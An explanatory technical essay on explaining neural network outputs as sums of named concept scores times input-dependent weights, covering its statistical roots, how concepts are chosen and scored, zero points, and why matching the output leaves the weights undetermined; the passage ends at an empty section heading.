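# Explaining neural network predictions with concept scores and input-dependent weights

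## What the explanation consists of

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which training sets so that the function turns an input, such as a photograph, into a useful output, such as the label "bird". A person can read every parameter and still not know why the network labelled a particular photograph a bird. One family of methods explains the output as a sum with one term for each *concept*, a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as a head, a wing or a grey beard. Each term is the concept's score multiplied by a weight, and its size is the part of the output that the concept accounts for. A second neural network computes the weights separately for each input.

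The explanation lists named concepts and the share of the network's score that each accounts for. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, gives an example for a photograph of a bird. The torso accounts for 47.4% of the score, the head for 17.8%, the wing for 7.1%, the legs and feet for 2.5%, and the places where head meets torso and body meets tail for the remaining quarter. Heat maps over the pixels, the more familiar kind of explanation, show where in the image the network responds, but they don't name what is there or give its share of the score.

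### The output, the concept scores and a linear model

A network that sorts images into classes first computes one raw number per class. A final step, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. If the raw number for "bird" is 3.0 and the only other class, "aeroplane", has 1.0, the probability of "bird" is about 0.88. If the aeroplane number rises to 3.0, the probability of "bird" drops to 0.5, even though the raw number for "bird" is unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore explain the number before the softmax, which doesn't depend on the other classes' numbers. If a network has several outputs, they train a separate explanation for each.

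Every concept has a number too. The *concept score*, written y_i for the i-th concept, measures how strongly a detector finds that concept in one particular input. The simplest way to get from concept scores to an output is a linear model:

output = b + w_1 · y_1 + w_2 · y_2 + … + w_n · y_n

Here b is a constant, and each concept has one weight w_i that is the same for every input. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why people can interpret such a model: its features correspond to observed quantities, each weight gives the sign and size of its feature's effect, and addition keeps the effects separate.

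A fourth convenience is that a linear model's weights are its *gradient* with respect to the concept scores. The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes when each quantity it depends on changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A weight of 0.2 on the wing therefore means that one more unit of wing score adds 0.2 to the output.

Linear models over concepts are still widely used, mostly inside concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gives an example in which the probability that the image contains something red feeds a linear rule that decides between "apple" and "pear". In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) trains models of this kind on bird photographs. Their concepts include wing colour and beak shape,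 and they use the same weights for all images.

### The formula, with two birds

The explanations treated here keep the sum and let the weights depend on the input:

output(x) ≈ b + alpha_1(x) · y_1 + alpha_2(x) · y_2 + … + alpha_n(x) · y_n

The input is x, and the output is that of the network under explanation. The constant b is the same for every input. The *weight* alpha_i(x) is the multiplier for concept i on this one input, and the *weight network* computes all n weights from x. (Papers also call it an explainer, a parametrizer or a context encoder.)

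Chen and colleagues motivate the formula with the example of a network that may rely mainly on the head to recognise a standing bird but give the wing more weight when the bird is flying. As an invented example, let b be 0.1.

| Concept | Standing: score | Standing: weight | Standing: contribution | Flying: score | Flying: weight | Flying: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
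| Torso | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum plus b | | | 3.0 | | | 3.0 |

Both sums are exactly 3.0, so the outputs alone don't distinguish the two photographs. But in the first, the head supplies 62% of the total contribution and the wing 3%, while in the second, the head supplies 21% and the wing 52%.

The flying bird's wing score of 3 means only that the detector finds a wing very clearly. The weight of 0.5 is how much each point of that score adds to the output, and the *contribution*, 0.5 times 3, is what the wing adds to the sum. A concept can have a high score and a low weight. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, show a photograph of a dark-eyed junco, a small songbird, in which their model detects eyes and beak, wings, and a tree trunk. The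 trunk is in the photograph, but it matters less for identifying the species.

The sign of a contribution depends on both the score and the weight. In a face-recognition example from Chen and colleagues, the score for "goatee" is negative, meaning the detector finds no goatee, and its weight for the target attribute "attractive" is also negative. Their product is positive, so the absence of a goatee counts in favour of the prediction. A bar chart of contributions can therefore show a tall positive bar for something that is not in the picture. Percentages like those for the two birds also stop making sense when contributions have mixed signs.

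The formula uses ≈ because the whole sum may not exactly match the explained network's output. The *residual* is the output minus the sum. If the network had given the flying bird 3.4, the residual would be 0.4, and no concept on the list would account for it. Chen and colleagues interpret the residual as the limit of what the chosen concepts can represent. This seems right if the weight network is perfectly trained. If it isn't, some of the residual comes from poor fitting, and the size of the residual alone doesn't show how much.

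### What varying weights buy, and what they cost

With a fixed weight, one more unit of wing score adds the same amount to the output in every photograph. This can make the explanation wrong even when the output is nearly right. For example, applying the standing bird's weights to the flying bird gives a sum of 2.9, which is very nearly right, but the head contributes 1.2 instead of 0.6 and the wing 0.6 instead of 1.5.

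Statisticians have long known about this kind of failure. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when a single model is fitted to a mixed population. If several groups are equally common, the model can describe an average case that matches none of them. In Simpson's paradox, the trend within each group runs opposite to the trend in the pooled data, so a single weight can have the wrong sign for every group.

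*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) gives a practical example in which a model classifies households as poor or not poor using survey answers and a satellite image of the area. The answers that indicate poverty in a city may differ from those that indicate it in the countryside. A human analyst would probably weigh the answers differently after looking at the image, and the weight network similarly uses the image to set the weights on the answers.

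The other usual argument for varying weights is accuracy, but the evidence for it is less clear. De Santis and colleagues write that weights which differ between samples overcome the bottleneck of standard concept models, and their model comes close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network. But the gain cannot come from the weights alone, because their model also represents each concept with a richer vector, and one of the models it beats, the self-explaining network, has varying weights too. Fixed-weight models also keep improving. On a standard set of bird photographs, Park raised accuracy from 67.5% to 72.4% by modelling which concepts tend to occur together, while keeping the final linear step the same for all images.

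One line can describe a whole model with fixed weights, but when the weights vary with the input, a statement such as "the wing counts for 0.5" holds only for one photograph and perhaps for others like it. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, call such models only locally interpretable.

A concept's weight also need not equal the gradient of the output with respect to that concept's score. Suppose the photograph of the flying bird is replaced by that of the standing bird. Applying the old weights to the new scores gives an output of 2.05, but the actual output is 3.0 because the weights changed along with the scores. Reading alpha_i(x) as "what would happen if this concept were weaker" assumes that the weights stay fixed, which the formula does not guarantee.

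The weights themselves come from a neural network, which is as opaque as the one it is supposed to explain. Chen and colleagues concede that their weight network is a black box but argue that the additive form still keeps the explanation transparent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, however, write that without further constraints, a model of this form is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. Each input has only one output from which to determine n weights, so a great many sets of weights fit equally well, which supports their view. Yao and colleagues make the same point about statistical models in general, that estimating a separate set of parameters for each observation is ill-posed without added structure, such as smoothness, sparsity or a grouping of the observations.

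### Explaining a finished network, or building the sum in

The formula has two uses. In the first, the sum is a second model that imitates an already trained network. In the second, the model itself computes concept scores and weights, and their weighted sum is the prediction. Marcinkevičs and Vogt, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, reserve "explainable" for the first case and "interpretable" for the second. Much of the literature uses the words interchangeably, so readers have to check which case a paper is about.

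Chen and colleagues argue for explaining a network after it has been trained. Networks with built-in explanations need special structures or training objectives, which limit the choice of design, and interpretability often conflicts with accuracy. Explaining the network afterwards leaves its performance unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who favour building the sum into the network, accept that later explanation may be the only option for a network that is already trained.

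Al-Shedivat and colleagues object that an explanation produced afterwards is never the basis of the prediction, and so may mislead. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, add that such explanations often take a lot of computation and tend to capture poorly how the trained network processes its inputs.

The objection is serious, but it can be applied too broadly. When the sum is the predictor, the residual is zero by construction, and the listed contributions add up to the prediction. The concept scores may still not carry the information, because the weight network also sees the input and could determine most of the prediction by itself. Someone judging an explanation therefore needs to check whether an imitation matches the other network's outputs and reasons, or, if the sum is the predictor, whether its concepts matter to the prediction.

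### Where the form comes from

The idea is older than its use with neural networks. Hastie and Tibshirani (1993), in *Varying-Coefficient Models*, studied regressions whose coefficients change as smooth functions of other variables. Fan and Zhang (1999), in *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models*, credit them together with Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and write the model as

Y = a_1(U) · X_1 + … + a_p(U) · X_p + error

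This is the same formula as the one for the two birds, written with different letters. The X's correspond to the concept scores, and U determines the weights. Fan and Zhang apply it to Hong Kong in 1994 and 1995, relating daily hospital admissions for circulatory and respiratory problems to levels of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and dust, with coefficients that change gradually over time. To estimate the coefficients at a given date, they fit an ordinary regression in which days closer to that date count more. Statisticians still extend the approach. For example, *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) makes every coefficient a function of the features and keeps only the constant term fixed.

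LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, used per-input weights to explain trained classifiers. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide one input into parts a person can see, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. They then make many copies with random parts removed (greyed out, in an image) and run the classifier on each. Copies closer to the original count more, according to a factor exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the influence fades. Finally, they select a small number of parts and use weighted least squares to fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and the weights of this linear model are the explanation.

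LIME resembles the Hong Kong regression, but uses artificial neighbours instead of neighbouring days. Its scores are cruder than concept scores because a patch is either present or absent, and some reasons can't be expressed as patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain. They also warn that the linear fit may be unfaithful where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. LIME also has to fit a new model for each prediction, and explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network of the period, took about ten minutes. A weight network is trained once and then needs only a single pass per input.

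Contextual explanation networks in 2017 and self-explaining networks in 2018 replaced separate fits with a network that produces the weights. In the former, one network takes the context as input and produces the weights of a small linear model, while in the latter the same input determines both the concept scores and the weights. Marcinkevičs and Vogt note that both closely resemble varying-coefficient models, with neural networks in place of the smooth functions, so the weights can depend on an image or a text rather than a date. Ji and colleagues classify this form as "generalized coefficient attribution" and trace it back to linear regression.

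Both of these designs build the sum into the predictor. Chen and colleagues (2018; published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019) instead used the same form to explain an existing network. They trained the weight network by *distillation*, using the existing network's outputs as targets instead of the true labels. They argued that training on human labels would bias the explanation towards what people think the reasons should be.

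## Choosing the concepts and scoring them

Only concepts on the list can receive credit in the sum, so the choice of concepts partly determines the explanation. Chen and colleagues allow any property that a trained model can score. Sources of concepts differ in how much work they take and how far one can trust the concepts' names.

### Where concepts come from

The concepts can come from the network being explained. A convolutional network contains *filters*, small pattern detectors that it applies at every position in the image. Adding up a filter's responses over all positions gives a score. Chen and colleagues did this with networks that each recognised one kind of animal. They checked which image regions activated each filter in the last convolutional layer, named the filter after the body part shown there, and added together the contributions of all filters with the same name. The networks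 had 256 or 512 such filters, and someone has to name each one only once, however many images are explained later.

This worked because a special training method had pushed each filter to represent a single part. Chen and colleagues write that a filter in an ordinary network usually represents a mixture of concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that several neurons may share one concept. The special training also works less well in networks with shortcuts around their layers, and Chen and colleagues left those networks out. In most networks already in use, names given to filters by hand will therefore be partly wrong.

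A second option is to choose the names first and train detectors for them. For their face experiment, Chen and colleagues used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They trained one network to predict all 40, then explained its score for one attribute, such as "young", using the other 39. Labeling takes the most work, because people have to check every training image for every concept.

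The labels can also be poor. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators independently label CelebA's 40 attributes. Only 12 attributes reached 95% consistency, and agreement was essentially random for high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face. Among 5,068 duplicate appearances of faces in CelebA, between 10 and 860 have contradictory labels, depending on the attribute. As many as 40% of the faces labeled as bearded may be labeled wrongly, even though annotators can agree on beards more than 95% of the time. Even if a detector reproduced the "pointed nose" labels perfectly, the reader might not know what it measures.

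CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, can replace the human labels. This is much cheaper, but Park warns that the concepts are only as reliable as CLIP, which may miss what an individual image shows. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) object to any predefined list of concepts, because nobody knows beforehand which ones a trained network encodes.

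Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learn the concepts instead. They use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers, here the concept scores, and then reconstructs the input from them. Reconstruction keeps the scores informative, and a penalty encourages the model to use only a few concepts per input. They show what a concept means with the training examples that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one concept's top examples had diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, and another's were stylised twos. No one has to label the concepts, but readers must guess each concept's meaning from a few extreme examples, and the guess may not fit inputs with middling scores.

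De Santis and colleagues get closer to human concepts by starting from a pretrained image network, which they leave unchanged. For each concept, they train a small module that turns the network's features into a vector, and they learn a reference vector to compare it with. The closer the two vectors are, the more likely the model is to give the concept a score of 1 rather than 0. They compared the learned concepts with human annotations using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. On bird photographs, their model scored 0.55, against 0.41 for a self-explaining network and 0.45 for a model that uses CLIP. This is clearly better but a loose match, and people still have to look through the images to name the concepts, one of which seems to mean "long, slender objects".

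Learned concepts can also be useful to the model without matching human ones. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, trained a model to choose driving actions. They used a pretrained object detector to cover everything outside the detected objects with noise, which pushed the concepts towards objects. The 21 learned concepts barely correlated with the dataset's 21 human labels, such as "green light", yet the model chose actions slightly better than one trained on those labels (average F1 of 0.618 against 0.610). This mismatch is mostly a difficulty for someone who has to explain a decision. One concept, for example, seems to respond to the right-hand side of every object. Sawada and Nakamura see the mismatch as a chance to discover new insights.

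Of the methods that learn their concepts, the one by Schrodi and colleagues seems best suited to explaining an existing network. It breaks the network's activations down into a set of directions, and scores a concept by how similar an image's activations are to its direction. The concepts therefore come from what the network represents, although people still have to name them. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the score of the matching concept dropped significantly.

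Finally, the concepts may be separate measurements, like the survey answers in the household poverty example. Their names come from the questionnaire, and their scores don't depend on a detector, though respondents can answer incorrectly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly recommend features that experts already use, such as the irregularity or elongation of tissue in a medical image. However, someone has to take the measurements for every new input. Such concepts also suit a built-in sum better than one that imitates an existing network. A network that receives only the satellite image cannot have used a household's answers, except where the image reveals them, so crediting an answer would describe a correlation rather than the network's reasons.

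### Scores that come from the wrong part of the image

Even an accurate detector may respond to the wrong part of an image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows an earlier model that correctly detects the inner side of a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but responds most strongly to the lamp's stem and the background. An ordinary label indicates only that the concept is somewhere in the image, so a detector can learn to respond to anything that usually appears with it.

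Yan and colleagues therefore mark the concept's region in some training images. Their model computes a map of responses for each concept, and the average over the map is the score. Three additions to the training objective tie the map to the marked region:

- The features inside the region have to match the filter for that concept better than the filters for other concepts.
- Responses should be positive inside the region and low outside it.
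- Blotting out the region should lower the score more than blotting out another part of similar size.

The third is needed because features at one position can carry information from elsewhere in the image. A map can therefore peak in the right place even when the score depends on something else.

To test the maps, they checked how often a 90 by 90 pixel window around the strongest response touched the correct part. On bird photographs, it did so 98.4% of the time with the region training and 17.8% without it. Classification accuracy (85.9% and 86.2%) and the precision of the concept predictions (32.0% and 32.8%) hardly differed, so the usual accuracy figures would not have revealed the poor localization. The right location also isn't enough, because the model still predicts many bird concepts poorly.

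The window is large enough that near misses count as hits. When Yan and colleagues removed the marked regions from test images, the average drop in score ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across datasets, so on some datasets the scores depend only weakly on the region. But with concept labels and regions for just 5% of the training images, the method located concepts better than every earlier model they tried, on all six datasets. Their model uses fixed weights, but the same scores could go into a sum whose weights vary with the input.

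### How many concepts

Chen and colleagues tested how much the number of concepts matters. They drew random subsets of the face attributes, trained new weight networks on subsets of different sizes, and compared the sums with the explained network's outputs for "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young". The more attributes they used, the better the sums matched the outputs. One of their measures was the *relative deviation*, the size of the residual divided by the range of the network's outputs over all images. In an earlier version of the paper, they report an average relative deviation of 0.075 with all 39 attributes. If the outputs ranged from −10 to 10, the average residual would have a size of 1.5.

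Testing random subsets of concepts shows how the number of concepts affects the explanation, but not how the choice of concepts does. Ten relevant attributes may well explain more than twenty arbitrary ones. Chen and colleagues also picked only targets that describe the whole face, because local features can describe a global attribute but a global attribute can't describe local features.

A small residual can also make a list of concepts look better than it is. Suppose the list has a single concept with a score of 2, and the output minus b is 2.9. A weight of 1.45 fits perfectly, whatever the concept is. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter measure, based on how closely the best possible function of the concepts alone could reproduce the network's output. This function doesn't take the image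 as input, so it cannot make up for missing concepts by adjusting the weights for each image.

They also prove that this error is at most L times the reconstruction error when the concepts are learned with an autoencoder from the network's internal representation. Here L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the representation. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the concepts could miss the output by at most 0.3 on average (as a root mean square).

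Long lists of concepts are hard to read, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want few concepts. Schrodi and colleagues instead keep a large vocabulary but use little of it for each image. Their model subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's score and sets negative results to zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it used about 21 of 3,000 concepts per image. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% when it used all the concepts and 80.9% for the original network. On bird photographs, it used a larger share of the concepts, about 81 of 200.

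### Concepts that occur together

Longer concept lists usually contain more overlap. Chen and colleagues' face attributes include "goatee", "moustache", "sideburns" and "no beard". For two of the three faces they show, the most important reasons for the "attractive" score include both "not chubby" and "no double chins", and it's not obvious whether these are separate reasons.

Suppose two concepts always have the same score, and in one image both score 2. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 give a total contribution of 1.2. So do weights of 0.6 and 0, or 1.0 and −0.4. The first pair of weights divides the credit equally, the second gives it all to one concept, and the third makes the other concept count against the prediction. We can't choose between them from the network's output. If the scores differ in a few images, the choice depends on those images, and small errors in the detectors can have a large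 effect on the weights. Fixed weights must at least fit all the images at once, while input-dependent weights can divide the credit differently in each.

Correlation between concepts can also affect the scores. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) studies detectors that represent each concept as a direction in a network's internal space, pointing from examples without the concept to examples with it. In CelebA, "beard" and "necktie" get similar directions because both are common in photographs of men, so a necktie can raise the beard score. The paper proposes further training that pushes the directions towards right angles while keeping each pointed at its own concept. Removing one concept from the network's representation then disturbs the other less. This should make each score depend less on the other concept, but beards and neckties still occur together in the photographs, so some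 doubt remains about which concept to credit for a prediction.

Park models the dependence instead of trying to remove it. In an illustration, three in four people with earrings also wear a necklace, but only one in four people without earrings do. Park explains this with hidden groups, such as "dressed-up" people, and treats the concepts as independent within each group. If a user corrects the score for earrings, the group probabilities change, which changes the probability of a necklace. On bird photographs, the share of correct concept predictions rose from about 95.2% to 96.1%. But the method doesn't settle which of two related concepts should get credit for the network's prediction.

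The simplest solution is to report related concepts together. In the example with equal scores, the pair contributes 1.2 in total, however the weight is split between the two concepts. Chen and colleagues do this when they add up all the filters for one body part, and one could treat the attributes for facial hair the same way.

### The zero point of a score

A concept's contribution also depends on which level of the concept counts as zero. A score of 2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. If the zero point moves to what was previously 2, the score and the contribution both become 0, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

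With fixed weights this does little harm. If c is the shift, then

w_i · y_i = w_i · (y_i − c) + w_i · c

The last term is the same for every input, so the constant b can absorb it. The weights stay as they were, and the concept's contribution changes by the same amount in every image. With varying weights, the equation becomes

alpha_i(x) · y_i = alpha_i(x) · (y_i − c) + alpha_i(x) · c

and the last term now differs between inputs. In the example of the two birds, the head had a weight of 0.6 for the standing bird and 0.3 for the flying one. Measuring the head score from 2 takes 1.2 away from the first sum and 0.6 from the second, and no single b can replace both. A weight network trained on the shifted scores therefore has to find different weights to match the same outputs. Letting b vary with the input would fix the sums, but then b could take over any part of the output, with no concept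 to account for it.

The missing goatee that counted towards "attractive" is a real case. Chen and colleagues don't give the numbers, so suppose that the score was −4 and the weight −0.1. If the weight stays the same, the contribution depends on the zero point as follows:

| Zero point | Goatee score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own zero | −4 | +0.40 |
| The average face, at −3.5 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
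| The clearest absence in the data, at −5 | +1 | −0.10 |

The absence of a goatee can therefore be a strong reason for the prediction, a negligible one or a slight reason against it. The detector's own zero probably means that a goatee is as likely as not, and few readers would think to compare a clean-shaven face with such an uncertain case. The problem affects nearly all the reasons in these explanations, since 12 of the 14 that Chen and colleagues list for the three faces are absences, such as "not blurry" and "no gray hair".

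Other methods put the zero elsewhere. De Santis and colleagues use scores of 0 and 1, so an absent concept contributes nothing. Yan and colleagues subtract the average score over the training images, so a concept contributes nothing when its score is average. They also divide by the standard deviation, which puts the concepts on comparable scales. Changing the unit is less serious than moving the zero, because doubling a score and halving its weight leaves the contribution unchanged. But the weights of different concepts are comparable only if their scores share a common scale.

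One should fix the zero point before training the weight network and state it next to the contributions. Zero should mean "absent" when explaining what a concept's presence adds, and "average" when explaining what sets an input apart. Contributions are comparable between images only if the images share the same zero. Retraining the weight network with another reasonable zero is also worthwhile. If a concept's contribution changes sign, an explanation that presents it as a reason for or against the prediction should state which zero it uses.

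## Why matching the output does not settle the weights

Once someone has chosen the concepts, their scores and the zero points, only the weights remain to be found. Suppose that three concepts score 2, 1 and 1 in a photograph, that the explained network's output is 4, and that b is 0. The weights then have to satisfy

2 · alpha_1 + 1 · alpha_2 + 1 · alpha_3 = 4

This is one equation with three unknowns. Four of its solutions are:

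| Weights | Contributions | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | Only the first concept matters |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | All three count in favour |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | Only the third concept matters |
| 3, −1, −1 | 6, −1, −1 | The second and third count against |

The residual is zero in all four cases, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one reading. There are infinitely many other solutions. Adding (1, −2, 0) to any of them gives another, because the first contribution rises by 2 and the second falls by 2. With the 39 face attributes that Chen and colleagues used, one could set 38 weights to any values and choose the last one to match the output, as long as the last concept's score isn't zero. This can happen even when the concepts are uncorrelated.

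### Why more data doesn't help

In an ordinary linear model, more data determines the weights. If photographs with scores (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) all have an output of 4, the only fixed weights that fit all three are 1, 1 and 1. When the weights vary by photograph, each new photograph adds one equation and three unknowns, so the outputs alone still don't determine the weights.

This count somewhat overstates the freedom, because a weight network is a single function and can't set each photograph's weights separately. But a flexible network can represent a great many alternatives. We can take any weights that fit, add c(x) · y_2 to the first, and subtract c(x) · y_1 from the second, where c(x) is any function of the input. The first contribution rises by c(x) · y_1 · y_2 and the second falls by the same amount. The sum is unchanged for every input, including those outside the training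 data, so we can't tell which weights are right by checking the fit on new photographs.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data could in principle determine it. According to *A tree-based varying coefficient model*, one can never guarantee identifiability for coefficients that may depend on the same features they multiply. Still, the paper's method recovered the true coefficients with reasonable accuracy in its numerical example. The way a model is built and trained can evidently favour sensible solutions, but one can check this only when the true coefficients are known.

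The coefficients were easier to determine in the Hong Kong regression on air pollution, because neighbouring days had different pollution levels but nearly the same coefficients. In most image explanations, the same photograph determines both the scores and the weights, so the scores cannot be varied freely while the weights stay the same.

Similar problems occur elsewhere in neural networks. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, an attention head combines one vector per word, using weights computed from the input. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that the head's output doesn't determine these weights when there are more weights than independent vectors. For example, 100 words with vectors of 64 numbers give at most 65 equations for 100 weights, including the requirement that the weights add up to 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025)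 looks for the algorithms inside small trained networks and finds many different parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given part.

The weights remain ambiguous even when the sum is built into the predictor. Such a model uses one particular set of weights, but another set would have given the same predictions. Ji and colleagues caution that a separate structure for contributions doesn't guarantee that the contributions are meaningful. The problem is harder when the sum imitates another network, because that network may contain nothing that corresponds to the weights. One then has to decide what a correct weight would be.

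### Slopes and shares

A weight can mean either a *slope*, the gradient of the output with respect to one concept score, or a *share factor*, a multiplier chosen so that the contributions add up to the output. The two are the same in a linear model with fixed weights, which is probably why people tend to read varying weights both ways at once.

Suppose a network responds only when two concepts are present together, so that its output is f = y_1 · y_2. At scores of 2 and 3, the output is 6. The slope for the first concept is y_2, which is 3, and the slope for the second is y_1, which is 2. Multiplying each slope by its concept's score and adding the results gives 3 · 2 + 2 · 3 = 12, twice the actual output.

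Share factors of 1.5 and 1 give the correct output, since 1.5 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 6, but they mispredict how it changes. If the first score rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises from 6 to 6.3. The slope of 3 correctly predicts an increase of 0.3, while the share factor of 1.5 predicts only 0.15. The share factors also aren't unique, because (3, 0) and (0, 2) give 6 too. Removing either concept would reduce the output to zero, so any division of the credit is somewhat arbitrary.

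The discrepancy comes from the changing weights. If the weights depend on the scores, the product rule gives

slope_i = alpha_i + y_1 · (rate of change of alpha_1 with y_i) + … + y_n · (rate of change of alpha_n with y_i)

In the example, let alpha_1 be y_2/2 and alpha_2 be y_1/2. When y_1 rises, alpha_2 rises half as fast, which adds 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 to the slope. Adding the 1.5 from alpha_1 gives the correct slope of 3. A weight therefore equals the slope only if the other terms cancel out or are zero.

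This assumes that the output depends on the input only through the concept scores. If the weight network also uses other information in the photograph, someone has to specify how the photograph changes when a score changes, and different choices can give different slopes.

### When the two meanings agree

Let f be the output as a function of the scores, with no offset, and write f_i for its slope with respect to y_i. If the slopes are also share factors, then for all scores

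y_1 · f_1 + … + y_n · f_n = f

To see what this implies, multiply all the scores by the same positive number t and write g(t) for the resulting output, f(t · y_1, …, t · y_n). By the chain rule, g′(t) is y_1 · f_1 + … + y_n · f_n, with the slopes taken at the new scores. Multiplying both sides by t gives

t · g′(t) = (t · y_1) · f_1 + … + (t · y_n) · f_n = g(t)

where the last step applies the first equation at the new scores. The derivative of g(t)/t is (t · g′(t) − g(t))/t², which is now zero. So g(t)/t is constant and equals its value at t = 1, which is the original output. This means that

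f(t · y_1, …, t · y_n) = t · f(y_1, …, y_n)

Doubling all the scores must double the output. The converse also holds, because differentiating this last equation with respect to t and setting t to 1 gives back the first one. Both directions are a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, for which multiplying all arguments by t multiplies the result by a fixed power of t, called the degree. The two meanings agree everywhere only when the degree is 1.

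Some non-linear functions satisfy this. For example, the square root of y_1² + y_2² is 5 at scores of 3 and 4, where its slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5. But this function has a sharp point where both scores are zero. A function of degree 1 that is smooth there must be linear, because f(y) equals f(t · y)/t for every positive t, and as t shrinks to zero this ratio approaches the sum of the scores weighted by the fixed slopes at zero. The two meanings can therefore agree for varying weights only if the function is not smooth at zero.

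Many neural networks do have kinks. A common building block, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show that if a ReLU network has no *bias terms* (the constants that most layers add), its output exactly equals the sum of each input times the output's slope with respect to that input. If the network has bias terms, the sum also includes each bias term times the output's slope with respect to it. The same should hold for the part of a network that turns concept scores into an output, if that part is also a ReLU network.

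One could therefore remove the bias terms. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, did so for a range of networks and reported a surprisingly small effect on accuracy. This is an option when designing a new network, but removing the bias terms from a network already in use would change the network being explained.

### What an offset changes

A constant b that is the same for all inputs changes little. The condition then applies to the output minus b, which has to double when the scores double. An offset that varies with the input removes the conflict altogether. In the example with the product, one can write

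6 = −6 + 3 · 2 + 2 · 3

The weights are now the true slopes, and the sum equals the output exactly. Any smooth function can be written this way by setting the offset to the output minus the sum of slopes times scores. But the offset of −6 is as large in magnitude as the output, and it isn't assigned to any concept. Percentages of the concepts' total contribution would therefore be shares of 12 rather than of the output, 6.

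LIME has such an offset because it fits a new constant for each input. Chen and colleagues use the same b for every input, so their weights have to make the contributions and b add up to the output, and in general they can't also be slopes.

### Shares that depend on the route

Slopes can still help divide the output when the contributions have to add up. *Integrated gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It averages the slope for each feature along the way and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The results add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs.

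For the product y_1 · y_2 with a baseline of (0, 0), the average slopes on the way to (2, 3) are 1.5 and 1, half the final slopes. Multiplying them by the scores gives each concept a share of 3. Hesse and colleagues prove the general rule that, for a function of degree k and a baseline of zero, each share is slope times score divided by k. The product has degree 2, so the undivided sum was 12 instead of 6. The shares also depend on the baseline. Starting from (1, 1), they are 2 and 3, which add up to the increase of 5. Choosing a baseline raises the same difficulty as choosing the zero point of a score.

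Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which shares and slopes rank two features in opposite order of importance. Their function is y_1 + 3 · y_2 when both values are at most 1, and 3 · y_1 + y_2 when both are above 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Values | Output | Slopes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| 2, 2 | 8 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| 4, 4 | 16 | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second at all three points. But the first feature's share is smaller at the first point, equal at the second and larger at the third, because the shares include the slopes from the first part of the route. This conflict is general. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method that gives one importance score per feature can always account for the whole output and also give constant scores wherever the function is linear. Both columns of the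 table are correct, but anyone presenting an explanation should state which of the two it gives.

### Explanations that fit noise

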